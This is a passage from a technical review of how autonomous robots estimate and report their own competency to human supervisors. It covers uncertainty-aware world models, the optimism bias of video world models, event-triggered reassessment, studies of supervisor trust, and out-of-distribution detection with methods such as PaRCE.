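In the noisy versions, they added random disturbances to the actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the permitted range. In another version of Pusher, they varied the arm's strength between 50% and 100% without giving the model this information. They compared the recurrent VAE with a probabilistic one-step network, which has no memory, and with a deterministic recurrent network, which has memory but always gives the same forecast from the same start. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) from 1,000 forecasts in CartPole and 1,000 starting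 conditions in Pusher.

| Test | Recurrent VAE | One-step network | Deterministic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| CartPole, average | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |
| Pusher, average | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |

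On noisy CartPole, both comparison models had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 0.5. The deterministic network can only forecast 0 or 1, so its score of 0.485 means that 48.5% of its forecasts were wrong, barely better than a coin toss. Without noise, the three models had similar scores on CartPole, so the recurrent VAE's advantage there comes mainly from how it handles randomness. When the arm's strength was hidden, the deterministic network did better than the one-step network, which suggests that memory mattered more in that test.

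The recurrent VAE was also the best calibrated of the three on Pusher, though not perfectly. The one-step network's forecasts clustered near 0 and 1. One would expect this overconfidence from a model that averages out a hidden cause.

The comparison between the models is fair because they all faced the same tasks. The usefulness of the forecasts is harder to judge because Acharya and colleagues give no success rates for the tasks. If the arm had succeeded in 94% of the runs with hidden strength, a constant forecast of 94% would have scored about 0.056, slightly better than the recurrent VAE's 0.060.

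### From a histogram to a competency statement

For one starting position in Pusher, Acharya and colleagues simulated 100 runs and plotted a histogram of the time the ball took to reach the target. The program adds up the bars to the left of 15 seconds, which contain 83 runs, and the resulting statement is "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds".

The same runs can be used to estimate other quantities without retraining. The estimated chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 m/s was 4%, and the runs also showed when the arm would first touch the ball and how long a joint might get stuck. An evaluator could use them to compute FaMSeC's outcome score, for example with seconds to spare as the outcome.

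With 100 runs, the 83% estimate has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. More runs would reduce this error but would not correct any errors in the model.

Acharya and colleagues acknowledged that their model captured only aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance. In an unfamiliar situation, it could give a confident forecast with no sign that it lacked relevant data. They also planned to test more complex and realistic environments. Because the forecast starts from a single observation, it can become outdated during a long task. Later work addressed this by updating the forecast during the mission.

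### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, estimated the missing epistemic uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a set of recurrent VAEs trained separately for the same task. The VAEs should learn similar behaviour where training data is plentiful but can differ where it is scarce, so their disagreement indicates how much uncertainty comes from a lack of data.

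They measure uncertainty as entropy, H:

total uncertainty = H(average of the members' forecasts)

aleatoric uncertainty = average of H(each member's forecast)

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

Suppose two members forecast whether the ball will reach the target. If both forecast a 50% chance, the average forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each member's forecast. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore zero, and the whole bit reflects chance. If one forecasts 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's forecast has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic.

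In the Pusher experiment, the researchers applied the formulas to the predicted states and separately forecast whether the ball would reach its target within 30 seconds.

| Condition | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| States outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

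Aleatoric uncertainty was highest with noise, and epistemic uncertainty was highest outside the training range, as they should be. But the ensemble did not separate the two perfectly, since it estimated 0.129 bits of aleatoric uncertainty in an environment with no randomness.

The forecast of success was also higher for the unfamiliar condition than for the noisy one. A supervisor who compared only the percentages would choose the task for which the model had the least relevant data. Since the results don't include actual success rates, it is unclear whether 84.3% was too optimistic.

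### Separating chance from ignorance over a long run

A generative model trained on too little data makes errors, and it may learn to represent them as randomness in the environment. Errors from limited data then count twice, as disagreement between ensemble members and as randomness. Over a long run, the two kinds of uncertainty also compound and affect each other, which makes them harder to separate.

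To reduce this double counting, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, first train an ensemble of ordinary recurrent networks to forecast the whole run. A VAE then learns the distribution of what remains. If y is the recorded result, ŷₘ the forecast of member m and ȳ the ensemble's average forecast, then

total residual = y − ȳ

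epistemic residual = ŷₘ − ȳ

aleatoric residual = total − epistemic = y − ŷₘ.

During training, the program picks a member at random for each batch of runs, and the VAE learns to generate that member's aleatoric residual. The final forecast is the member's forecast plus a sampled residual.

Suppose three members forecast that the ball will move 8, 9 and 13 cm, an average of 10 cm, and it actually moves 11 cm. For the first member, the total residual is 1 cm (11 − 10), the epistemic residual is −2 cm (8 − 10) and the aleatoric residual is 3 cm (11 − 8). If the environment involved no chance, those 3 cm would be the member's error, so the name "aleatoric" attributes too much to chance. The training loss partly compensates for this by comparing the corrected forecast with the recorded run, and it never uses a single residual as the true effect of chance.

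The group tested the residual VAE on a noisy Pusher and on a simulated drone that had to reach a target in a given time. The drone carried a payload whose mass the model could not observe. They repeated each test with less training data, using a tenth of the original amount for Pusher. The Brier scores come from 250 scenarios in each environment.

| Test | Residual VAE | Recurrent VAE of 2022 | One-step network |
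|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, more data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, less data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, more data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, less data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The residual VAE scored best in every test, and its simulated runs matched the distribution of real ones most closely. But with little drone data, it was hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%. The one-step network's drone forecasts were so poor that reversing each one, for example from 90% to 10%, would have improved its score.

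The older recurrent VAE did far worse here than in the first paper, where it scored 0.119 on noisy Pusher. This test set a time limit, while the earlier one required a low ball speed, but the group does not explain the difference in scores. A method whose score can change this much between two versions of a small simulated task needs new validation before anyone relies on it elsewhere. The group left tests on a real drone as a long-term goal.

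### From state vectors to video

Listing everything that matters in a cluttered kitchen is much harder than describing a ball and an arm with twelve numbers. Since 2025, several groups have used world models that generate video. The model receives camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the frames the cameras should record next. The policy responds to these frames as if they were real. At the end, a person or a *vision-language model* (a network that can answer questions about images) decides whether the robot in the video completed the task.

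The procedure is close to the one from 2022, but its main purpose is to help developers compare policies without long trials on real robots. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where 2,500 test runs of OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work. OpenVLA is a *vision-language-action policy*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such policies learn largely from human demonstrations, so this work extends the method to large learned policies more than to deep RL in the strict sense.

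Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes one of the larger tests of a world model's forecasts against real robots. The team adapted the company's Veo video model to a two-armed robot and compared its forecasts with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The model ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks but underestimated their success rates.

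The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The videos showed that this last change was so harmful because the robot reached for more familiar objects, such as a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. In another video, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it, and the real robot did the same when the team recreated the scene with props.

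These forecasts covered only eight seconds, and people scored the videos. Longer tasks are harder because errors accumulate in video too. Ma and colleagues examined generated runs over 40 seconds and found that objects changed identity and the viewpoint drifted, even in models whose first few seconds looked plausible. Adding memory improved the longer runs considerably.

They also found that some standard measures of video quality are misleading. A model that generates a still picture scores well on background consistency, even though its output shows none of the robot's actions. General visual quality correlated strongly with their main score for a world model, but some correlation was inevitable because that score depends on how good the video looks as well as on whether the outcomes are correct.

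### Why a high correlation is not enough

Researchers usually report the agreement between predicted and real success rates as a Pearson correlation. This measures the strength of the linear relationship between them, as the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains. In *PlayWorld* (2026), the correlation was 0.88 across 18 policies, each with 20 real and 50 simulated runs. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each judged on the same 90 sessions.

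The Gemini Robotics team and others also report the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, they consider all the pairs it forms with other policies that the model ranks in the wrong order, and take the largest real difference in success rate. They then average these differences over all policies. A score of zero means the model ranks every pair correctly.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time, and a world model predicts 40%, 45% and 10%. The correlation is about 0.95. The model ranks the top two policies in the wrong order, but their actual success rates differ by only 10 points, so the rank violation is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. Both figures look good, although every prediction is 20 to 40 points too low. This may not matter to a developer choosing between policies, but a supervisor who requires an 80% chance of success would wrongly reject the first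 policy.

The 0.983 also comes from an easier problem than forecasting a new task. The world model received each session's first image and sequence of actions, so the policy did not have to respond to generated frames. A robot that assesses itself before a task does not have that sequence. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses the more realistic setup, in which the policy chooses each action from the generated frames, and notes that different world models can then lead the same policy to act differently.

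A policy's success rate, even if perfectly accurate, is an average over many starting positions. For a supervisor to judge whether a particular mug on a particular table is within the robot's competency, the model's predictions must distinguish likely successes from likely failures among individual runs. The Brier scores of 2022 and 2023 tested this for small simulated tasks, but a correlation between policies' average success rates does not test it.

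### Invented successes

The direction of the error varies. Veo's predictions were too low, while both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found both errors in one model by comparing its predictions with results in the LIBERO robot simulator. OpenVLA, which had supplied some of the model's training data, succeeded on 91% of runs in one group of tasks, but the model predicted 69%. With a little random noise added to its actions, OpenVLA's success rate across all tasks fell to 9%, but the model predicted 50%.

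Quevedo and colleagues stress that the model still ranked the noisy policies correctly against one another. But its predictions for the original policy average only about 42% across the four groups of tasks, weighted equally, compared with 50% for the noisy version. The real averages are about 67% for the original and 9% for the noisy version. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the model can rate a bad policy above a good one when the bad policy's actions are unfamiliar.

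*MiraBench* (2026) calls the tendency to predict success for failing actions *optimism bias*. In one of its examples, a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows a successful grasp and lift with no visible flaw. This probably happens because the model was trained mostly on successful runs and so generates the most common ending.

This bias affects weak policies most. In tests with *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model's predictions followed the line 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the success rate in a conventional simulator. The predicted success rate would be about 18% for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time and about 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Further training on alternative actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

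Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, examined the problem on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They adapted a published world model to the scene using only successful demonstrations, then gave it the actions from 71 real runs that had failed. In 65 cases, the model's prediction was closer to the image of a successful ending than to the image of the actual failure. This measure probably exaggerates the problem, because on a separate set of 15 failures, 13 predictions counted as successes by this measure but only eight did according to human raters.

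They explain that demonstrations usually contain only one action for each situation, so a model can fit the data perfectly by predicting the outcome from the situation alone and ignoring the action. Training on random actions, as in the 2022 method, largely avoids this problem because the data include different actions taken in similar situations, but this training would be slow on a real robot and could cause damage.

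Xu and colleagues therefore take a successful demonstration and change the actions from some point onwards, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the cup early. They run the altered actions to see what happens, then train the model on both the failures and the runs that still succeed. In two tests on the real arm, the model wrongly predicted success for 10 out of 30 failing runs, compared with 27 out of 30 after training on successes alone.

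In a simulated comparison with equal numbers of failures, the altered demonstrations were much more useful than the policy's ordinary failures. The gap between the model's average scores for successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with ordinary failures.

Such repairs can have side effects when the same network also controls the robot. In one simulated experiment, training on altered grasps reduced the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 runs to 17. Less optimism also doesn't always mean better forecasts. On one group of longer tasks, the repaired model predicted success for only 2.5% of failing runs, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successful ones, so a supervisor who followed its forecasts would almost never use the robot for those tasks.

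## Reassessing during the mission and telling the supervisor (2022–2025)

A forecast of complete runs is useful to a supervisor only if it covers the outcomes that matter for the mission, and only while the conditions it assumes still hold. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder and their partners worked on both problems between 2022 and 2025. They started from FaMSeC's outcome score, which compares the total rewards of simulated runs with a minimum. In *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022) added a version called *generalized outcome assessment* (GOA), which scores outcomes a supervisor can name, such as the number of targets visited.

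Conlon, Acharya and colleagues gave a fuller account in February 2025 in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*. They argue that a supervisor cannot tell from a reward total which part of a mission succeeded, and has to understand the reward function to set a sensible minimum total. Their simulated aircraft, for example, gains 10 points for reaching a target and loses 0.01 for being at ground level. The researchers tuned these values for the planner, and no supervisor would weigh a crash so lightly against a target.

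### Scoring ranked outcomes

To compute GOA, the program simulates the task many times and records the outcome of interest for each run. It sorts the outcomes into classes and numbers them from the least to the most desirable. The supervisor chooses the lowest acceptable class, z*. If P(z) is the share of runs in class z, then

DUPM = Σ (z − z* + 1) · P(z), summed over the classes from z* upwards

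DLPM = Σ (z* − z) · P(z), summed over the classes below z*

GOA = (DUPM − DLPM)/(DUPM + DLPM).

If three classes have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and class 2 is the standard, DUPM is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3 and DLPM is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The ratio is 6.5 and the score is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. If the supervisor raises the standard to class 3, the score falls to −0.17 with the same probabilities.

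The "+ 1" gives credit to runs that only just meet the standard, which would otherwise add nothing to the score. With only two classes, failure and success, the score reduces to the variant of the outcome score that counts only probabilities, 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success. With more classes, it also depends on how the evaluator divides outcomes into classes. Merging classes 2 and 3 into a single "acceptable" class lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.6, although the robot's behaviour and the standard are the same. The formula also treats all steps between neighbouring classes as equal, so the evaluator has to choose classes for which this is reasonable.

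Supervisors would normally see a verbal label instead of the number. In the 2025 article, any score above 0.5 is labeled "very good" confidence, which Conlon and colleagues describe as a high certainty of success. But with two classes, a score of 0.5 means a 75% chance of success, so a robot with "very good" confidence could fail almost one run in four. In an earlier study with human participants, the boundary for "very good" was 0.75, so the score of 0.73 would be only "good".

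### Knowing when to forecast again

A confidence score computed before departure reflects what the robot's model contains at that moment. In one simulated test from *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal within 60 seconds of driving, and its confidence was high at the start. After about 20 seconds, it came to rough ground that was missing from its model, and its confidence dropped when a new forecast included that ground. After about 40 seconds, it came to a wall, and its confidence fell almost to zero. A supervisor who had seen only the first report would still have expected the robot to arrive on time.

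A new forecast every second would have caught both changes, but each one took 46 seconds on average. *Event-triggered* GOA (ET-GOA) instead makes a quick check at every step and repeats the forecast only when the check finds something unexpected. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, set out the procedure:

1. Before the task, the robot simulates it in a world model, reports the GOA score and stores the range of states that the model predicts for each time step.
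2. At each step, it compares its observations with the stored predictions for that time. It does this separately for each quantity that the designers chose to monitor, such as its position along each axis.
3. If even the most surprising observation is above a threshold δ, the robot carries on.
4. Otherwise, it simulates the rest of the task from its present state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new score.

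The *surprise index* measures how compatible an observation e is with the predicted distribution p. It is the total probability of all results less likely than e:

SI(e) = ∫ p(x) dx, over all x with p(x) < p(e).

The index is near 1 when the observed result was among the most likely under the model's prediction, and near 0 when it was among the least likely. Suppose the robot's predicted position along its route is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 9 metres, the index is about 0.32. If it is at 7.5 metres, the index is about 0.01, and a threshold of 0.05 would trigger a new forecast.

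This check partly addresses the model-validity factor, which Israelsen and colleagues had given no general way to compute. It tests the model only on what the robot observes during the task. A model that predicts a very wide range of states will also pass easily, because almost any observation falls within that range.

Even a correct model will cause false alarms. For a single monitored quantity, the index falls below 0.05 in 5% of checks by chance. With three independent quantities, at least one does so in about 14% of checks, or eight or nine times a minute if the robot checks every second. In the simulated wheeled-robot tests, the researchers kept the predicted standard deviation of the position at 1 metre or more, which should prevent many false alarms but also delays real ones. At a threshold of 0.1, the robot had to be about 1.6 metres from its predicted position to trigger a new forecast,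 on a course only 10 metres long.

### Tests of event-triggered forecasts

Conlon and colleagues first tested ET-GOA in 2023 on a simulated delivery robot that could choose among three destinations. Craters damaged the robot, and dust disturbed its movements. The researchers trained its policies with a simple form of reinforcement learning that does not use neural networks. The training included no obstacles, so the robot had not learned to avoid them. One version of the robot picked a destination at random, another used a single GOA forecast at the start, and the third used ET-GOA and could change its destination on the way. Each version attempted 100 deliveries with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles moved after ten steps.

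With fixed obstacles, the two versions that assessed themselves made significantly more deliveries than the random one and did not differ from each other. When the obstacles moved, ET-GOA did significantly better than both alternatives. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared, so a supervisor could also learn that a task had become easier. The test was favourable because the world model was a copy of the test environment except for the obstacles that the robot had not yet seen.

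The wheeled-robot tests used a simulated and a real Clearpath Jackal. The robot followed fixed waypoints and could stop for an obstacle but not drive around it. In the real trials, the unexpected obstacles were sandbags and a large cardboard box. Over 20 runs per condition, the average surprise index was significantly lower, indicating more surprise, when the model lacked these obstacles than when it included the sandbags. The results were similar in simulation. Motion-capture cameras located the real robot, and printed markers identified the obstacles, so the experiment largely removed perception errors.

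The researchers also compared seven thresholds in simulation, using a forecast at every step as the reference. Higher thresholds triggered more forecasts, which brought the reported confidence closer to the reference (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75) but took more computing time (which had a correlation of 0.86 with the threshold). The researchers judged a threshold near zero to be a good compromise, though they suggest that a Mars rover might need a more sensitive setting than a food-delivery robot.

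The time saved depends on how often something unexpected happens. A check took 0.003 seconds, so 60 checks take less than 0.2 seconds. Making 60 full forecasts would take about 46 minutes, while a robot that forecasts once at the start and once for each of two obstacles would need about two minutes and 20 seconds.

The check reacts quickly, but the supervisor has to wait for a new report because each forecast takes 46 seconds. That is most of the robot's 60-second limit, although these experiments counted only driving time toward the limit. The Jackal's check added another delay because it monitored only the robot's position. The robot could detect a box, add it to the world model and stop, yet keep its old confidence report until its position was surprising enough to trigger a reassessment. The delivery robot monitored the number of craters and dust zones in view, so it could reassess before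 reaching them.

### What supervisors did with the reports

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested whether it helps people when a robot reports its own proficiency before the task. They recruited 155 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the mission. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself, and driving into a crater ended the task in failure. The map showed only the area near the robot and places it had already explored.

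Each participant did about eight tasks, half with a report and half without. The report was a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." For some participants, it was based on 100 simulated runs and the original reward-based outcome score, while for others it was random. Some participants had a robot that drove well, and others had one that made random moves half the time.

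| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Informed report or none | Task outcome | Significantly fewer failures, Cramér's V = 0.22 |
| Informed report or none | Trust in the robot's capability | Slightly higher, not significant (p = 0.06) |
| Informed report or none | Trust in the robot's reliability | Slightly higher, not significant (p = 0.25) |
| Good or erratic driving | Task outcome | Significantly fewer failures with good driving, V = 0.35 |
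| Good or erratic driving | Trust in capability and reliability | Much higher with good driving, Cohen's d = 1.13 and 1.0 |

Cramér's V runs from 0 (no association) to 1, and Cohen's d is a difference in standard deviations. Conlon and colleagues call the reports' effect on task outcomes moderate, but their test statistic and sample size imply a V of about 0.15, which is small. The analysis also seems to treat each task as independent, although each participant did several, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The reduction in failures is probably large enough to remain statistically significant after a moderate correction for this.

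Participants left more of the driving to the robot when it reported "fair" confidence or better than when it reported "bad" or "very bad". This was measured as the number of moves by the robot minus the number by the participant, divided by the total. Participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a report. This may have been sensible, because aborting lost 3 of a task's 5 points and failing lost all 5, so aborting was better than letting the robot drive if its chance of success was below 40%. But because more tasks were aborted, fewer failures did not necessarily bring an equal increase in successful deliveries.

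Participants tended to follow the robot's reports, accurate or not. If the robot assesses itself badly, a supervisor who relies on its reports may make worse decisions than one who has none. The trust questionnaire would not reveal this, because its questions were mainly about the robot's performance, and participants may not have counted the quality of the reports as part of that.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, report better performance, better-informed choices of autonomy level and increased trust. The project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, attributes this paper and the other one to the same grid-world game, so they do not confirm the results independently. The evidence is stronger for better decisions than for greater trust, as in Israelsen's 2019 delivery-truck experiment.

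The evidence on updated reports is much weaker. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, published in January 2024, the first author played the supervisor in ten demonstration runs with the real Jackal. A box blocked the robot's path, ET-GOA triggered a new forecast, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and returned control. After another forecast, the robot reported "very good confidence" and reached the goal.

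This shows that the software works in a complete system, but there were no outside participants, no comparison without reports and no effect sizes. The supervisor also knew the robot's weakness and had a live video feed, which might have been enough to show that the robot was stuck. The article leaves full studies with human participants to future work.

### A learning-based aircraft

The Jackal used a conventional planner and controller, with no learned policy. The group's deep RL example is a small fixed-wing surveillance aircraft. In the first tests, in 2022, it had to hold a given altitude and keep its sensors on a single target zone. In the 2025 article, it has 60 seconds to visit six targets, and a target counts as visited when the aircraft passes within 25 metres. The simulated aircraft weighs 2.6 kg and has a wingspan of 2.6 metres.

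Conlon and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how the aircraft moves, but did not train one as the policy. They generated 40,000 one-minute flights (almost 28 days of flying) with random control movements in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and used them to train a recurrent network to predict 18 quantities, including position, speed, wind and battery level, up to ten seconds ahead. During a mission, the aircraft uses this network with the same kind of planner as in the Pusher experiments of Acharya and colleagues.

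To assess a mission, the program simulates 25 complete flights from different initial headings and speeds. The researchers compared calm air with a constant wind of about 7 m/s. In calm air, the aircraft visited three targets and had an average of 52% of its battery left. In the wind, it visited 2.5 targets on average and had 27% left. These are the reports that a supervisor would receive:

| Supervisor's question | Calm air | Wind |
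|---|---|---|
| Will at least 40% of the battery remain? | Very good confidence | Very bad confidence |
| Will it reach the first target within 20 seconds? | Very good confidence | Very good confidence |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good confidence | Even chance |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad confidence | Very bad confidence |

The answers are more useful than one overall score because they show which goals the wind endangers. A supervisor could send the aircraft in the wind to photograph one target quickly, but not to cover three. However, "very good confidence" of arriving within 20 seconds does not convey the risk of a very late arrival. The average time to the first target was almost the same in both conditions, but in the wind some flights reached it only in the last few seconds of the minute.

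The perfect score for visiting three targets in calm air also overstates what 25 flights can establish. Even if all 25 succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. The Jackal used ten simulations for each forecast, and if all ten succeed, the rate could be as high as 26%. The GOA formula does not account for the number of simulations, so a supervisor would see the same score after ten straight successes as after ten thousand.

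All the flights were simulated, and no human supervisor took part. The article also doesn't check the forecasts against a separate set of missions, so it has no Brier score or other measure of calibration. The results show that the score changes sensibly with the wind, but not how often a real aircraft with "very good" confidence would succeed.

### When the model itself is wrong

The 25 flights behind each aircraft report came from Gazebo, although the article's diagram of the method shows them coming from the learned model. Gazebo was also the "real" environment in these experiments. If the learned network predicts the wind's effects incorrectly, the planner selects poor actions, the simulated flights go badly and the report correctly predicts a poor outcome. The report therefore accounts for errors in the learned model, but only because the program can test the planner in a perfect copy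 of the world.

A real aircraft would not have such a copy. If the network also produced the forecasts, underestimating the wind would lead to both an overly ambitious course and a report that the aircraft would complete it. A separate simulator would help if its errors were different, but it could also be wrong about that day's weather.

ET-GOA can detect some of these errors in flight, but it does not correct the model. Suppose a ground robot has 60 seconds to drive a 20-metre route. Its model predicts a speed of 0.5 m/s, which would take 40 seconds, but the ground is soft and the robot moves at half that speed, so it will need 80. After 8 seconds, it is 2 metres behind its predicted position, and the surprise index triggers a new forecast. If the new forecast still uses 0.5 m/s for the remaining 18 metres, it gives a total of 44 seconds, so confidence stays high. The check will trigger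 about every 8 seconds, but the forecast will not exceed the limit until the robot has been driving for more than 40 seconds.

The robot must therefore update its model as well as its starting point. The Jackal did this by adding the obstacles it detected. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* acknowledges that real obstacles are harder to interpret, since a robot may be able to drive over a cardboard box but not a concrete block of the same size. It suggests that the supervisor could supply information the sensors miss. Another option is to lower the reported confidence after repeated alarms, even when each new forecast looks good.

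A fixed-wing aircraft also has less time to reassess than the Jackal, which can stop while it does so, because the aircraft has to keep moving to stay up. The 25 simulated flights took about 47 seconds to run on a laptop. The simulated aircraft seems to average about 12 m/s on its way to the first target, and at that speed it would fly about 560 metres in 47 seconds, slightly more than the distance from its starting point to the farthest target. Conlon and colleagues mention earlier work that saves time by reusing parts of old simulations, but a change in the weather could make those simulations invalid just when the supervisor needs a new report.

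## Recognising situations the robot was not trained for (2016–2026)

ET-GOA makes a new forecast once the robot's progress no longer fits the old one. A robot with a camera could get an earlier warning by recognising that its surroundings are unlike its training data. Researchers call such surroundings *out-of-distribution*. The neural network that interprets the images already produces a confidence score, but that score is often too high when the images are unfamiliar.

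Most image classifiers end with a *softmax* function, which turns the network's raw scores aₖ into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(a_c) / Σ exp(aₖ), summed over all classes k.

Suppose a lunar rover's classifier was trained to recognise only smooth ground, bumpy ground and craters, and an astronaut walks into view. The classifier has no "none of these" option, so if its raw scores are 6, 1 and 0, softmax gives smooth ground a probability of 99%. Pohland and Tomlin (2024) measured this problem in *PaRCE* using images of a simulated moon. Softmax probabilities were so often close to 1 that a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the images with unfamiliar objects would also have rejected every correctly classified image.

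### A second model that predicts failure

One early remedy was to train another model to predict when the vision system would fail. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) did this for a small drone that flew through a forest, estimating depth with a single forward-facing camera. For each image, the drone's software classified possible flight paths as clear or likely to end in a collision. On training flights, the researchers classified the same paths again using a stereo camera's depth measurements, which they treated as correct. They measured how well the software had performed on each image by the share of paths it had classified correctly.

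The second model learned to predict this performance from 50,000 images and the motion between them. It needs only the camera input, so it can raise an alarm before the vision system finishes processing it. When the model's failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and moved without rotating for about three seconds to get better images. With this protection, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to step in, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 m/s. The model raised alarms for overexposed images, fast rotation and open ground, which was new to it.

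Daftry and colleagues also compared the separate model with the vision system's own uncertainty about depth. The model predicted failures better, even without access to the vision system's internal workings. Because it learned from actual errors, it also covered what they call "familiar but difficult instances", which a detector of unfamiliar images would miss.

UT Austin described its part in the CAML programme as research on how robots can build competency models of their perception algorithms. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021), partly funded by DARPA, connects a failure predictor to a route planner. One network marks the parts of an image where the robot's depth estimate is probably wrong, for example on a reflective surface. Two more networks use only those parts to estimate whether the robot will crash or get stuck. Because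 they don't receive the rest of the image, they are less likely to overfit to the appearance of the training building.

The planner stores a probability of failure for each stretch of its map and updates it in the form of odds:

new odds = odds suggested by the latest images × old odds / initial odds.

If the initial probability is 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and the predictor estimates 50% from the images on each pass, the probability rises to 50% after one pass and 90% after two. This calculation treats the passes as independent evidence, although the same glass door could mislead the predictor in the same way both times.

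A real wheeled robot with this planner completed all 31 tasks in two unfamiliar indoor settings, while a planner that learned about each place only by failing there completed 24. In simulation, the predictor identified failures correctly more than 70% of the time in a new environment. Most of its errors involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples.

### PaRCE: classifier confidence and reconstruction error

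*Probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation* (PaRCE) adds a measure of how familiar an image is. Pohland and Tomlin define competency as the probability that the classifier's answer is correct, and start from a lower bound:

P(correct) ≥ P(correct if the image is familiar) × P(familiar).

The classifier's highest softmax probability serves as the first factor. The second comes from an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. It trains on the same images as the classifier, so it should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The calculation has four steps:

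1. The classifier gives each class c a probability p_c. The highest of these is p_max.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds the image, and the program measures the error ℓ.
3. For each class, the program compares ℓ with the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the errors on familiar images held back from training. This gives a familiarity F_c = 1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
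4. The program averages the familiarities, weighted by the class probabilities, and multiplies the result by p_max:

competency score = p_max · Σ p_c F_c.

Suppose that every class has a mean error of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, that z is 1, and that p_max is 0.95. An image with an error of 2 has a familiarity of almost 1 and a score of 0.95. At an error of 5, the familiarity is 0.5 and the score is about 0.48. At an error of 7, the score is 0.02, although the classifier's confidence is still 0.95.

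Pohland and Tomlin choose z so that the average score on the held-back images is as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy on them. This calibrates only the average score, and only for familiar images, so the classifier may not be right on 30% of unfamiliar images with a score of 0.3. The lower bound also ignores any correct answer on an unfamiliar image, so PaRCE in effect counts every unfamiliar image as a failure.

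On the lunar images, PaRCE separated correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for an ensemble and 0.76 for softmax (guessing would give 0.5). It was slightly worse at separating correct answers from errors on familiar images, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.93 for the ensemble and 0.91 for softmax. On German speed limit signs, where only the 20 km/h sign was new, PaRCE and softmax both scored 0.94. A 20 sign looks much like a 30 sign, so the reconstruction error probably added little.

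### From a score to a map and a route

A regional version of PaRCE shows the rover where the unfamiliar object is, which a single score for the whole image cannot do. It divides the image into segments, removes a segment and uses another network to fill the gap from the surrounding pixels. If the filled-in pixels differ greatly from the real ones, the segment gets a low score. The segment scores, which range from 0 to 1, form a map of the image.

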